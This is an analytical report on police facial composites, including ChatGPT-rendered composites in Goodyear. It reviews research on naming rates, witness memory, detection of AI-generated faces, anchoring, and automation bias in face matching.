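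The early EvoFIT was similarly limited because it built its faces from a model of about 70 young men. Frowd, Hancock and Carson reported in *EvoFIT* a naming rate of 10 per cent, against 17 per cent for E-FIT, and identified the targets' age as a limiting factor. A witness who saw a 55-year-old man commit a crime might have correctly judged that every face on the screen was wrong and still have had to choose one.

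Better tools have since raised naming rates. In the 2015 analysis, Frowd and colleagues pooled 23 studies that followed police procedures, in which 432 people each made one composite and 637 tried to name them. They concluded that EvoFIT composites were "over four-times more identifiable" than sketches and composites from feature systems such as E-FIT and PRO-fit.

That figure compares odds, not naming rates. The estimated naming rates, adjusted for other differences between the studies, are 56.0 per cent for EvoFIT, 21.7 per cent for sketches and 14.7 per cent for feature systems. The odds of a correct name are therefore 56.0/44.0 = 1.27 for EvoFIT and 21.7/78.3 = 0.28 for sketches, a ratio of about 4.6. EvoFIT's naming rate is only about 2.6 times that of sketches. Compared with feature systems, EvoFIT's odds are 7.4 times as high and its naming rate is about 3.8 times as high.

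Even 56 per cent is probably more than police could expect. Only one of the 41 sets of results in the analysis exceeded it, and its witnesses made their composites immediately after seeing the photograph. After one or two days, with a standard interview, the rates were 18 to 46 per cent for EvoFIT, 7 to 16 per cent for sketches and 0 to 11 per cent for feature systems.

EvoFIT's developers helped write the analysis, and most of its comparisons are between different studies. Only one study tested EvoFIT and a feature system side by side, using composites of snooker players made after two days. The naming rates were 22 per cent for EvoFIT and 4 per cent for the feature system. EvoFIT's advantage is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

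EvoFIT's developers attribute its success to having witnesses recognise faces instead of describing them. Goodyear's method starts with a description and a drawing, so the figures for sketches are a better guide than EvoFIT's to what Goodyear's images contain before ChatGPT renders them. Nobody has measured whether the rendering raises or lowers the naming rate.

The witness's memory matters as much as the tool. Portch, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of forensic delay*, isolated the effect of memory by varying only the time between seeing a face and making a composite of it. Forty students each saw a photograph of a footballer they did not know and made a composite with PRO-fit, either immediately or after 3–4 hours, two days or a week. Forty football followers then tried to name the footballers from the composites.

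| Delay | Correct name | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3–4 hours | 12.4% | 26.8% |
| 2 days | 9.0% | 34.0% |
| 1 week | 3.1% | 53.6% |

The software did not change, so the fall in correct names must come largely from the witnesses' fading memories. The wrong names after a week are more worrying for the memory check. Portch and colleagues think these composites had become generic and so resembled other people more often than the target. A witness whose memory has become similarly generic has little reason to object to such a face.

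A second experiment tested a way to preserve the memory. Half the witnesses wrote down everything they could remember about the face 3–4 hours after seeing it, and all the witnesses made a composite the next day. The early description raised the naming rate from 25 to 47 per cent. Wrong names fell from 23.5 to 16.5 per cent, although that difference could be due to chance.

Portch and colleagues also tested adding a step to the interview in which witnesses judge the person's character from the remembered face, such as how outgoing he seems. They expected this to help witnesses recognise when a composite has become a good likeness, which a memory check requires. Correct names rose from 30 to 42 per cent, but wrong names also rose, from 15 to 25 per cent. In the 2015 analysis, the same kind of interview slightly reduced wrong names, so its effect on errors is unclear. The evidence is stronger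 for the early written description, which costs the police almost nothing.

### How witnesses rate their own composites

A witness who can't improve a composite might still know it is poor. Police already rely on this to some extent. According to Davis and colleagues, operators are more likely to recommend publishing a composite if they think the witness was good and confident in the likeness. Operators judge this partly from how satisfied the witness says they are.

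Davis and colleagues tested whether witnesses can judge the likeness of their own composites. They used EFIT-V, a program that works much like EvoFIT. It produces colour faces that look like photographs, so it is one of the closest older equivalents of an AI-rendered composite. Twenty-six adults and 31 children aged 6 to 11 each watched a video of one of two actors and made a composite soon afterwards. They then rated it from 1 to 10 for its likeness to the actor and, separately, for the chance that someone who knew him would recognise it. Another 128 students, about a third of whom knew the actors, rated the likeness of every composite by comparing it with stills from the video.

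The makers scored their composites 5.7 on average, and the independent raters scored them 2.7. This gap alone is weak evidence, because people who have just spent half an hour on a picture may score it more generously than people who haven't. The comparison between age groups is stronger evidence, because the children scored their own composites higher than the adults did (6.4 against 4.9 on average), but the independent raters scored the children's composites lower (2.1 against 3.3).

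Within each group, Davis and colleagues checked whether the makers who gave higher scores had made better composites. For the children, the correlation was 0.01, so they could not tell how good their composites were. Some of the children's composites were nevertheless better than most of the adults', and a seven-year-old made the best of them.

For the adults, the correlation was 0.46, so their scores accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the independent scores. Davis and colleagues suggest that police could use adults' ratings when deciding whether to publish a composite. That seems reasonable if the rating is one consideration among several, but the evidence is thin. With only 26 adults, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. There were also only two targets. If one actor was easier to depict, makers and raters would both have scored his composites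 higher, even if the makers could not tell a good picture of him from a bad one. The delay was also shorter than it usually is in real cases.

The adults had all said they were satisfied with the composite before they scored it, yet they gave it a middling average of 4.9. They had approved it despite considerable doubt. A department that records only the witness's approval loses this information, which a score out of ten would have kept.

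People can overrate a likeness even when they don't have to rely on memory. In the trial by Zaltron and colleagues, the makers scored their composites higher than the independent evaluators did in 75 per cent of cases, even with the target in view. In the rest, the difference was marginal. Zaltron and colleagues suspect that being satisfied with a composite kept some makers from producing a better one. The same could well happen to a witness who has spent two hours on a composite at a police station and wants to help.

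The independent scores are also an imperfect standard. When six of the evaluators in that trial repeated their scoring after 72 hours, their scores changed by more than 20 points out of 100 on average, and some changed by more than 50. This noise makes it harder to detect any insight that makers have. It should matter less in the study by Davis and colleagues, which averaged the scores of 128 raters.

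Few other studies seem to compare witnesses' confidence with the quality of their composites. Portch and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which witnesses who described the face more accurately also made better composites, but police can't know how accurate a description is until they know who the person is.

### How many wrong images remain after approval

The effect of a witness's approval also depends on how many images were wrong to begin with. Let e be the share of images that are wrong before the witness sees them, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate. Wrong images that the witness passes make up e(1 − c) of the total, and correct images that the witness passes make up (1 − e)(1 − f). The share of approved images that are wrong is therefore:

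P(wrong | approved) = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

In an invented example, 80 of 100 images are wrong, and witnesses reject 30 per cent of the wrong images and 10 per cent of the correct ones. They therefore reject 24 wrong images and 2 correct ones, and approve 56 wrong images and 18 correct ones. About 76 per cent of the 74 approved images are wrong, which is only slightly lower than the 80 per cent before review.

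The next table keeps the false alarm rate at 0.1 and varies the other two values, which are again invented.

| Catch rate | Wrong after approval, if 80% were wrong before | Wrong after approval, if 40% were wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 7% |

In the first row, witnesses flag wrong and correct images equally often, so their approval is no evidence that an image is right. Approval multiplies the odds that an image is wrong by (1 − c)/(1 − f), where c is the share of wrong images that witnesses flag and f is the share of correct images they flag. With c = 0.3 and f = 0.1, that is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, a small reduction.

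Nobody knows the real values for AI-rendered composites. The naming studies don't measure them, because a composite that few people can name is not necessarily wrong. Any estimate of e also depends on how large an error in the likeness must be before the image counts as wrong.

In Goodyear, a witness who objects to an image is shown a revised one. This reduces errors among the approved images only if the changes tend to make the face more accurate, which depends on whether the witness can recall what the changed feature should look like. If every revision were as likely to be wrong as the first attempt, and the witness judged each one equally well, 76 per cent of the images finally approved would still be wrong.

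A single catch rate also does not distinguish errors that the model adds from errors in the witness's memory. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 of the 80 wrong images are wrong because the witness misremembers the face, and 20 because the model changed something the witness remembers correctly. An attentive witness might catch all 20 of the model's errors but would have no reason to flag the other 60. If the witness also approves 18 of the 20 correct images, 60 of the 78 approved images are wrong, or 77 per cent. A better generator would not lower that figure much either. The police would need witnesses to remember faces more accurately, for instance by asking for a written description within a few hours of the crime.

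## Whether forensic artists and face examiners can find the errors

A forensic artist interviews the witness, draws the face from the answers and corrects the drawing until the witness is satisfied. Some artists are certified by the International Association for Identification, a professional body, according to EBSCO. In Goodyear, the artist also puts the drawing into ChatGPT and sees the result before the witness does, so he is the obvious person to check it. Because he never saw the offender, he can compare the result only with the drawing and the interview notes.

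### What the artist knows about the drawing

Alyson Sieminski is one of six forensic artists in the Michigan State Police. She told Bello Castro (2025, *Forensic artist says AI can't replace much of what she does*) that while she draws, she keeps showing the witness the sketch and asking what would make it look more like the face they remember.

A forensic artist who revises a drawing with a witness learns which parts of it matter to the witness. If the witness has the artist redraw the jaw four times but never mentions the ears, the artist has to make up the ears. A supervisor who later compares the drawing with the AI rendering has no reason to treat the two features differently, but the artist knows that a changed jaw is serious and that the ears were a guess. Artists should therefore be better than anyone else at checking a rendering against the drawing, though nobody seems to have tested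 this. The advantage lasts only as long as the artist remembers the interview or has good notes of it.

Rendering a drawing with AI makes the picture harder to explain afterwards. Kirt Messick, a Phoenix police artist profiled some years ago in Fronteras Desk's *Meet The Artist Who Helps Phoenix Police Catch Bad Guys*, drew in Photoshop but made every mark himself because he might have to testify about how he had arrived at a face. An artist who uses ChatGPT can explain the drawing and the instructions, but not why the model produced a particular ear. The law professor Andrew Ferguson told The Washington Post that "in court, no one knows how the AI works", as quoted by Gizmodo.

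Someone who is "good with faces" may be good at drawing a likeness that other people recognise, telling a generated face from a photograph, or face matching, which means judging whether two images show the same person. Someone who does one of these well may be no better than average at the others. A source check is closest to face matching, because the reviewer has to decide whether the rendering still shows the man in the drawing.

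### The Goodyear artist's trials

Before Goodyear released its first AI-rendered composite, Mike Bonasera ran a better test than a source check. He put old drawings through ChatGPT and compared the results with the real faces of suspects police had since identified. PetaPixel reports that he found the resemblance striking, and he told Clark the results were "jaw-dropping" every time.

Bonasera was right to use people whose faces he could look up, because it made an identity check possible. But there are two reasons not to rely on the result. First, drawings of people whom the police later identified are probably better than average, since a good drawing makes an identification more likely. Second, Bonasera knew which face each picture was meant to show, and a resemblance is much easier to see with the right face alongside. In the 2005 experiment by Frowd and colleagues, students matched most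 composites to the right photograph from a set of ten, but people who knew the men could seldom name them from the composites alone.

A rendering may also resemble the suspect simply because the drawing did. It would be useful to compare whether the rendering is closer to the suspect than the drawing was, but Bonasera has not reported doing so.

None of the published accounts gives the number of drawings he tried. He had been drawing for about five years and makes at most seven composites in a typical year, so he probably had no more than about 35 to choose from, and fewer that showed people the police had identified. If he tried ten, a method that fails a quarter of the time would still have about a 6 per cent chance of producing ten images that looked right (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). The department did not immediately answer when Phoenix New Times asked what training or research had come before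 the first use.

Clark's report included a demonstration with a similar weakness, in that it didn't rely on anyone's memory. Schoolchildren drew the reporter from a photograph, and ChatGPT turned their drawing into a lifelike face.

In a controlled trial, the researchers would know who each target is, but the people making the pictures would not. Volunteers could each look at a stranger's photograph and describe the face to a police artist a day or two later. The artist would draw the face and use an AI model to render the drawing. A fixed rule would set how many versions to make and which one to keep, so that no one could run the model ten times and choose the best face.

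Judges who do not know which face is the target would then see either the drawing or the rendering, but not both, and try to pick the target from photographs of similar-looking people. People who know the target would try to name the person shown. The results would include every drawing, even those that produced a very poor rendering. If the renderings did worse than the drawings, the department would be better off publishing the drawings.

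The same trial could measure how well the artist finds errors in the renderings. Researchers could secretly alter some renderings, for example by narrowing the nose, and ask the artist to mark every feature that departs from the drawing. They could then count the catches and the false alarms. Comparing the marks with the target's photograph would also show how often the artist had marked a feature that matched the target's face.

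### Artists as witnesses

An artist's training might still make them a better judge of faces. In *Drawing the Artist*, Joyce and Frowd (2025) had ten fine-art students or graduates and ten people without art training act as witnesses. Each looked for 30 seconds at a photograph of an unfamiliar actor from the British soap opera *EastEnders*. About a day later, they described the face and worked with a trained operator to make a composite of it using the EvoFIT program. Twenty fans of the series then tried to name the characters from the composites.

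The fans made 100 attempts to name each group's composites. They gave the right name 51 times and a wrong name 25 times for the artists' composites, compared with 32 and 50 times for the others. When a fan offered a name, it was right 67.1 per cent of the time for the artists' composites and 39.0 per cent for the others. The difference is large but uncertain, because each group made only ten composites. After adjusting for other factors, Joyce and Frowd estimate that the odds of an accurate name were 5.4 times as high for the artists' composites (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 27).

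This does not show that artists can find errors in other people's images. The artists in the experiment had seen the target, and several said that they had mentally drawn the face while looking at it, which a police artist cannot do with an offender they never saw. Joyce and Frowd also attribute the benefit to how artists perceive and remember a face, not to any help they gave another witness. Nobody asked the artists to judge someone else's composite, and none of them had made a composite before.

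In this experiment's interviews, the artists mentioned 80 details of the faces in total and the non-artists 124, yet the artists' composites were better. For one character, 20 per cent of fans named the composite from a non-artist who gave 18 details, while every fan named the one from an artist who gave ten. Long interview notes give a police artist more to check when reviewing a rendering, but one that agrees with all the notes may still be a poor likeness.

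### People who match faces for a living

A department could give the review to someone chosen for skill at face matching, since being a police officer doesn't guarantee that skill. Some groups of police and passport officers do no better than the general public on standard tests, according to *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers* (Robertson, Noyes and colleagues, 2016). The researchers tested four officers from London's Metropolitan Police who were super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. All four scored well above normal, even with poor-quality images.

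*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) compared super-recognisers with forensic face examiners, whose job is to compare facial images. The two groups were similarly accurate, but the super-recognisers tended to decide quickly and confidently, and leaned towards answering that two images showed the same person. That would be a drawback in a source check, where the reviewer is looking for changes, so an examiner seems the safer choice.

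Neither group's results apply directly to reviewing AI-rendered composites. In a matching test, people normally compare two photographs and judge whether they show the same person. Someone reviewing an AI-rendered composite compares it with a pencil drawing and needs to list the features that changed. Two pictures can easily pass as the same man even if his nose is narrower in one of them. Matching skill should transfer better to AI-enhanced photographs, because both images are photographs.

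Passport fraud suggests how easily people miss small differences between faces. Fraudsters blend photographs of two people into one, called a morph, so that both can use the same passport. Norwegian SciTech News (2025) reports that border control officers in a 2022 study accepted nearly a third of the morphs they saw. A morph differs from each person in many small ways, much like the composite with "six subtle differences" that Nathan Wessler worries about.

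### Telling a generated face from a photograph

Most recent experiments on people and AI faces test instead whether people can tell them from real ones. *Too good to be true* (Dunn, White and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 super-recognisers with 89 motivated volunteers whose face skills were also above average. Each person judged 200 faces, half of them real, after the researchers had removed pictures with obvious flaws. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the super-recognisers were right 57.3 per cent of the time and the volunteers 50.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The super-recognisers scored 15 points higher than a more typical sample, which would put that sample at about 42 per cent.

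People were confident anyway. In *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026), Amy Dawel, one of the researchers, said that experience with popular tools such as ChatGPT gives people false confidence, because the most advanced face generators produce more realistic faces than those tools do. Higher confidence went with more correct answers among the super-recognisers but not among the volunteers. Combining the answers of eight super-recognisers improved accuracy considerably, whereas combining the volunteers' answers made no difference, so adding more ordinary reviewers would not help on this task.

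Short training helps some people detect AI-generated faces. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), participants saw six generated faces with visible flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that met the face oddly. They then judged ten practice faces and learned after each one whether they were right. The training took about five minutes, and separate groups took the test without it.

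| Group | Generated faces caught | Real faces wrongly flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 37% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 36% |
| Ordinary participants, untrained | 31% | 46% |
| Ordinary participants, trained | 51% | 51% |

The last column is a calculation from two averages that Gray and colleagues report. One is sensitivity, d′, which measures how well people tell the two kinds of face apart. The other is bias, c, which is positive when people lean towards answering "real". If z(F) is the point on the standard normal curve below which a share F of the area lies, the share of real faces flagged follows from:

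z(F) = −c − d′/2

For the trained super-recognisers, c was −0.023 and d′ was 0.738, so z(F) is −0.346 and F is about 36 per cent. These estimates are rough because they use group averages, but they show how often each group flagged real faces, which the first column leaves out. Training raised the ordinary participants' catches by 20 points, but they then flagged about half of the real faces too, so they did no better than chance. The super-recognisers caught many more generated faces without flagging more real ones.

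Even this gain depends on visible flaws, which likeness errors often don't leave. Gray and colleagues expect the gain to shrink as generators improve, and they describe two earlier experiments with morphs that support this prediction. Training worked when the morphs still had blurred hair and jawlines, but not when the researchers had removed those flaws.

Results also vary with the generator. Gray and colleagues used StyleGAN3, which generates faces of nonexistent people, and their untrained ordinary participants did worse than chance. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026) used faces from diffusion models that covered several ethnic groups, and participants judged the real faces to be real more often than they did the generated ones.

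In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could spot faces generated by ChatGPT, which Goodyear also uses. Participants spotted only about 20 per cent of the faces of invented people. The researchers then had ChatGPT make new pictures of 100 celebrities from photographs, and participants spotted 32 per cent of these. Knowing a celebrity's face well did not help, as the estimated rate was 34 per cent for the least familiar celebrities and 29 per cent for the most familiar.

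In a third experiment, the researchers put two real photographs of the celebrity beside each picture and labelled them as real. New participants spotted 56 per cent of the generated faces, but also rejected 38 per cent of the real ones, up from 30 per cent. When the researchers removed the labels and asked which of three pictures, if any, was generated, participants found it 33 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. Anyone reviewing an AI-enhanced photograph should therefore know for certain which file is the original.

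The reference photographs helped because participants could check identity against them, but police have no such photographs while the target is unknown. The experiment also does not show that ChatGPT can produce a good likeness from a drawing, because ChatGPT was given a photograph of each celebrity and had probably been trained on many more. Participants judged only whether a picture was a real photograph, so someone who accepted a generated face as real may have found the likeness good or overlooked an error in it.

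### Why detection does not help with a labelled composite

Everyone who reviews a Goodyear composite already knows that it is AI-made, so being able to detect AI-generated faces does not help them find its errors. Suppose a reviewer who could recognise every generated face looked at 100 AI-rendered composites, 40 of which had the wrong nose. The reviewer would flag all 100, including the 60 with the correct nose, and would not know which 40 were wrong. Detection is useful when nobody knows where a picture came from, for example when a member of the public sends in what appears to be a photograph of the suspect.

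In the detection research, Dunn and colleagues found that AI faces were more average than real ones, and that super-recognisers treated this as a warning sign. Nobody has tested whether ChatGPT also makes the face in a police drawing more average. If it does, the face would lose some of what makes it recognisable. In the 2005 experiment, people named distinctive men from their composites more often than ordinary-looking ones. An artist who hasn't seen the offender may still be able to catch this kind of change by comparing the rendering with the drawing, to see whether it has straightened a crooked nose or evened out a lopsided mouth.

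### What artists say about AI rendering

Bonasera does not expect ChatGPT to replace artists. He told McFarland that technology cannot do the interview, and he told Clark that whoever uses the program still needs some artistic ability to capture a likeness. His main argument for rendering is that lifelike faces attract more public attention than pencil drawings. He also likes being able to change a face instantly while the witness watches.

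Sieminski objects to AI pictures themselves, which she told Bello Castro are "meant to be more aesthetically pleasing" and "not meant to be accurate". This fits the training of many generators, which rewards realism. She also believes that a model cannot produce an accurate picture of someone who isn't in its training images. That goes too far, because a generator can combine features into faces it has never seen, though it may well lose an unusual feature such as a scar. She is more open to using AI in a few years to show how missing people may have aged, a task in which the artist starts from a photograph.

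Both artists have had encouraging experiences. In 2022, Michigan police published one of Sieminski's drawings after an assault and received 12 to 15 credible tips within about five hours. They later arrested a man in Alabama. But the police had also published a description of his vehicle, so the case is not a fair test of hand drawing. Bonasera's trials are not a fair test of ChatGPT either. The two artists disagree about whether a rendering keeps the likeness of a drawing, and neither has the data to settle the question.

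Both think a person has to do the interview. The police in Aichi, Japan, are testing a system that is meant to let people who cannot draw produce reliable composites, in a trial that runs from April 2026 to September 2027. Japan Today's *Police develop AI system to make quick investigative sketches* describes an earlier demonstration in which students looked at an officer for about 30 seconds. They entered his sex, approximate age, nose size and hairstyle, chose the closest of four generated faces and made small changes. It took about ten minutes, and one student thought the result resembled the officer. But with no drawing and no long interview, a later reviewer would have only those few entries to check the face against, so only the witness could notice an error in a feature that was not entered, such as the jaw.

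## How a first image limits later correction

A witness who notices that the jaw in an AI-generated face is the wrong width still has to say how wide it should be, and the jaw on the screen can influence the answer. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means adjusting too little from a first value or image. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman first proposed the theory, according to the encyclopedia entry *Anchoring effect*.

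"Judgment under Uncertainty: Heuristics and Biases" (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which volunteers watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach an estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that got a 10 and 45 per cent in the group that got a 65, even though the number had nothing to do with the United Nations. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

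A witness correcting a face goes through much the same steps, first saying whether the nose is too narrow or too wide and then how far to change it. Unlike a random starting point, the first image is based on the witness's own description, so it deserves some weight, but the witness may give it too much.

One explanation for anchoring is insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move in the right direction and stop too soon. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw the numbers in descending order and 512 among those who saw them in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and not adjusted the result upwards enough.

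The other explanation is selective recall. When people consider whether an anchor could be right, they mostly think of evidence that fits it. A witness shown an image with a narrow nose may search their memory for signs that the man they saw had a narrow nose and find some.

A witness might stop correcting the image too soon, recall mainly the details that match it, or do both. Witnesses who only stop too soon still have a sound idea of how the person looked, so another round of changes should bring the image closer to it. Further rounds won't help if witnesses recall selectively, because their idea of the person's face is already skewed towards the image.

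### Correcting the width of a nose

A simple model treats the final judgement as a weighted average:

final judgement = w × anchor + (1 − w) × own estimate

The weight w runs from 0, where the anchor has no influence, to 1, where the person repeats the anchor. In the wheel of fortune experiment, the anchors were 55 points apart and the two groups' estimates were 20 points apart. If the groups would have given the same estimate without the wheel, w is 20/55, or about 0.36.

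Suppose an AI-rendered composite shows a nose 36 millimetres wide, and the witness would have estimated 42 without seeing it. If the composite's width has a weight of 0.4, the witness asks for a nose of 0.4 × 36 + 0.6 × 42 = 39.6 millimetres. These numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted the model to facial composites. But *Anchoring effect* reports anchoring in judgements of length, weight and volume, and judging a nose is more like these than like answering a question about the United Nations.

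If the man's nose is 42 millimetres wide, the nose in the corrected image is 2.4 millimetres too narrow. But if it is 38 millimetres wide and the witness misremembers it as 42, the corrected width of 39.6 is closer to the truth than 42. Anchoring therefore improves a face when the first image is more accurate than the witness's memory. A generator tends to fill in whatever the description leaves open with typical features, so anchoring should harm the likeness least when the offender looks ordinary and most when he has an unusual nose, which is also one of the features people would recognise him by.

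In the model, repeated correction should help. If the witness judges the 39.6-millimetre nose with the same weight, the next request is for 41.0 millimetres and the one after that for 41.6. In practice, the witness may stop earlier, because someone who can't distinguish from memory between noses less than 3 millimetres apart will accept the one at 39.6. The formula also keeps the witness's own estimate at 42, but seeing the wrong nose several times could change what the witness remembers.

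### Editing a finished face

A chatbot's first picture is already a complete face. The witness comments on the parts that seem wrong, and everything else stays roughly as the model made it. In the formula, a feature that nobody mentions has a weight of 1.

Suppose a generated face has 20 features that matter for recognition, and eight of them are wrong. The witness asks for changes to six features, four of them wrong, and the model corrects those four perfectly. The witness then approves the whole face, including four wrong features that nobody discussed.

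Software that edits only a marked region makes this explicit. At each step of removing noise, IdentiFace combines the old and new faces with a formula much like the one for anchoring:

new face = mask × regenerated face + (1 − mask) × previous face

The mask is 1 inside the region the witness has marked and 0 outside it. This protects features the witness has already approved, but it also preserves any errors outside the marked region.

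Changing one region of the face at a time can also prevent a witness from improving the likeness. Suppose the likeness would score 60 out of 100 at the start, 55 with only the nose widened, 57 with only the mouth widened and 75 with both. A witness who undoes every change that makes the face look worse will reach 75 only by asking for both changes at once. Since people recognise faces largely as wholes, this could happen fairly often.

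A sketch starts with much less detail than a finished AI rendering. In a doctoral thesis on composite sketches, Kuivaniemi-Smith (2023) distinguishes two methods. The artist either shows the witness reference pictures of features or hairstyles, or has the witness compare the developing sketch with the face they remember. Both methods can anchor the witness, because a reference picture gives them a first version of a feature and each line drawn affects how they judge the next. But a half-finished sketch has visible gaps, so the artist has to ask about missing features such as ears, which nobody has a reason to ask about when a finished rendering already includes them.

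In Goodyear, the witness works on a drawing before seeing the rendering. That should limit the model's influence on the features in the drawing, because the witness has already settled on them. It does less to limit the model's influence on details that first appear in the rendering, such as eye colour and skin texture.

Programs such as EvoFIT show the witness a screenful of faces with noses of many widths, so no single nose is the starting point. Anchoring could still develop over several rounds, because each new set of faces is based on the witness's earlier choices. EvoFIT's higher naming rates may come from its reliance on recognition, so they do not show that anchoring is weaker. No published experiment appears to have directly tested anchoring when witnesses make composites.

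### A real face as the standard of comparison

IdentiFace retrieves a real face after each round, which gives the witness another starting point. Liu and colleagues call this face a "reference anchor" and see it as a benefit. They argue that witnesses often can't give clear editing instructions because they have nothing objective to compare the generated face with.

The retrieved face is a photograph of a real person, but it isn't independent evidence of what the offender looks like, because the software finds it by searching with the generated face. If the generated nose is too narrow, the search will tend to return a man with a narrow nose. The witness then sees that the generated face matches a real person's, and may take the match as a sign that the nose is right.

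The display may also change how the witness judges the likeness. The witness is supposed to compare the generated face with a memory, but with two faces on the screen, it is easier to compare them with each other. Next to a man who is obviously not the offender, a mediocre likeness might look good, and the witness might approve it for that reason.

The number of real faces a witness would see depends on how quickly the search succeeds. In the trial, volunteers could see the target's photograph. Each round showed them the top result from each of two recognition systems, and successful attempts took an average of 1.25 to 6.33 rounds, depending on the target. A witness who needs six rounds could therefore see up to 12 images of real people, possibly including the same person more than once.

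If the offender is in the database, the display can be very useful because the witness may recognise him. Police can't know beforehand whether he is in it.

### How people use a face-matching program's answers

The closest measurements of how a first answer affects a reviewer come from face matching. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments with 608 people in Britain. Each person judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84. For the second set, some also saw a facial recognition system's answer, "same" or "different", and were told to correct it when they thought it was wrong.

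The real system behind these answers made no mistakes on the test, so the researchers reversed some of its answers to see whether people would catch errors. They usually chose the pairs on which the system had come closest to a mistake. The table shows the average accuracy of the groups that had help.

| System's answers | People | Alone | With the system | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate | 53 | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% |
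| Very accurate, with a similarity score | 48 | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% |
| Accurate, people told how accurate | 45 | 76.6% | 84.0% | 92.9% |
| Accurate, people not told | 52 | 74.3% | 81.2% | 92.9% |
| Poor, people told how poor | 46 | 73.9% | 73.6% | 54.8% |
| Poor, people not told | 49 | 76.0% | 75.0% | 54.8% |
| Wrong only on pairs that are easy for people | 38 | 75.3% | 82.9% | 90.5% |
| Wrong only on pairs that are hard for people | 47 | 76.5% | 83.1% | 90.5% |

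A good system improved people's accuracy by about 7 to 10 points, while the groups without help barely changed. But every group with a good system did worse than the system would have done alone. In the first row, the system was right on 82 of the 84 pairs, and people with its help were right on about 70. They must have overruled about 12 to 14 of its correct answers on average, depending on how many of its two errors they caught.

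People also kept some of the system's errors. In that experiment, accuracy on the pairs with wrong answers fell by about 5 points when the photographs showed the same person and by 15 points when they showed different people. The seventh row is more troubling because it covers obvious mistakes, on pairs that people working alone judged correctly at least 89 per cent of the time. A wrong answer from the system made people less accurate even on these pairs, although Carragher and Hancock had expected them to correct it easily and do better than the system did alone.

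The poor system did not lower people's average accuracy, which Carragher and Hancock take as a sign that people do not follow such answers uncritically. They may be right, but average accuracy is not enough to show it. The system was right on 55 per cent of the pairs and wrong on 45 per cent, so if people followed it slightly on all of them, the gains from its right answers would almost cancel out the losses from its wrong ones.

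In a 2024 follow-up on trust, 160 Americans judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with a system they knew was right 95 per cent of the time. Their accuracy rose from 82.2 to 91.3 per cent with the system's help. The 130 people who said beforehand that they trusted the system improved by a median of 10 points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who did not. But those who trusted it were also worse at catching its errors. On the pairs that the researchers had chosen as the system's errors, both groups were right about 78 per cent of the time without help. When they saw the system's wrong answer, those who trusted it were right on 53 per cent of these pairs and the others on 67 per cent.

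These figures approximate a catch rate and a false alarm rate. Across both groups, people caught about 56 per cent of the system's errors and overruled about 7 per cent of its correct answers, a figure calculated from the published averages. Because the system made only two errors in 40 pairs, people corrected fewer answers (1.1 on average) than they made wrong (2.6).

Whether such a check is worthwhile depends on how often the machine is wrong. If e is the share of its answers that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, checking improves on the machine alone when:

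e × c > (1 − e) × f

With a catch rate of 0.56 and a false alarm rate of 0.07, checking helps when more than about 11 per cent of the answers are wrong. The poor system in the table was wrong far more often than that, and people were much more accurate than it was. AI-rendered composites may well be wrong more than 11 per cent of the time too, so the finding that people make a good machine worse does not justify leaving out a witness or an artist. However, a matching task has only two answers, so rejecting the wrong one gives the right one. Someone who rejects the nose in a composite still has to work out what it should look like.

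Individual results also varied widely around the averages. In the follow-up, 15 of the 160 participants made no mistakes with the system's help. People who matched or exceeded the system's own accuracy tended to be better at matching faces to begin with, and higher trust was associated with better results. But people's ratings of their own ability had no significant relation to their accuracy.

### When wrong answers are rare

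The experiments so far used equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. A border officer sees very few impostors, and a reviewer who mostly sees good renderings will also have little practice in rejecting a bad one. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) made only 16 of 160 pairs non-matching. They used a real system's unaltered answers, which were correct for every pair. Participants knew that the system had been more than 99.9 per cent accurate on earlier pairs.

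Each participant judged a pair alone, then again with the system's answer. One group of 54 saw a similarity score between 0 and 1, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups became more accurate, by similar amounts. Nobody judged every pair correctly, although copying the system's answers would have given a perfect score. One possible reason is that participants anchored on their own first answers and adjusted too little after seeing the system's.

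Participants who saw only "match" or "mismatch" also became more willing to answer "match", so they missed more of the non-matching pairs. This happened even in judgements they made before seeing the system's answer, and most of the shift occurred in the first half of the test. Asking for an independent judgement first therefore does not fully protect a reviewer who has just seen a long run of "match" answers. Showing the similarity score reduced the problem, because people could see when the system was close to its threshold and changed their confidence less.

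### Anchoring and automation bias

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy deserves. It can have the same result as anchoring. A witness might leave a generated nose too narrow because it was the first nose they saw, which is anchoring, or because they think the software must be more accurate than their memory, which is automation bias. An artist's drawing could cause anchoring as easily as ChatGPT could, but automation bias depends on the witness knowing or believing that a machine made the face.

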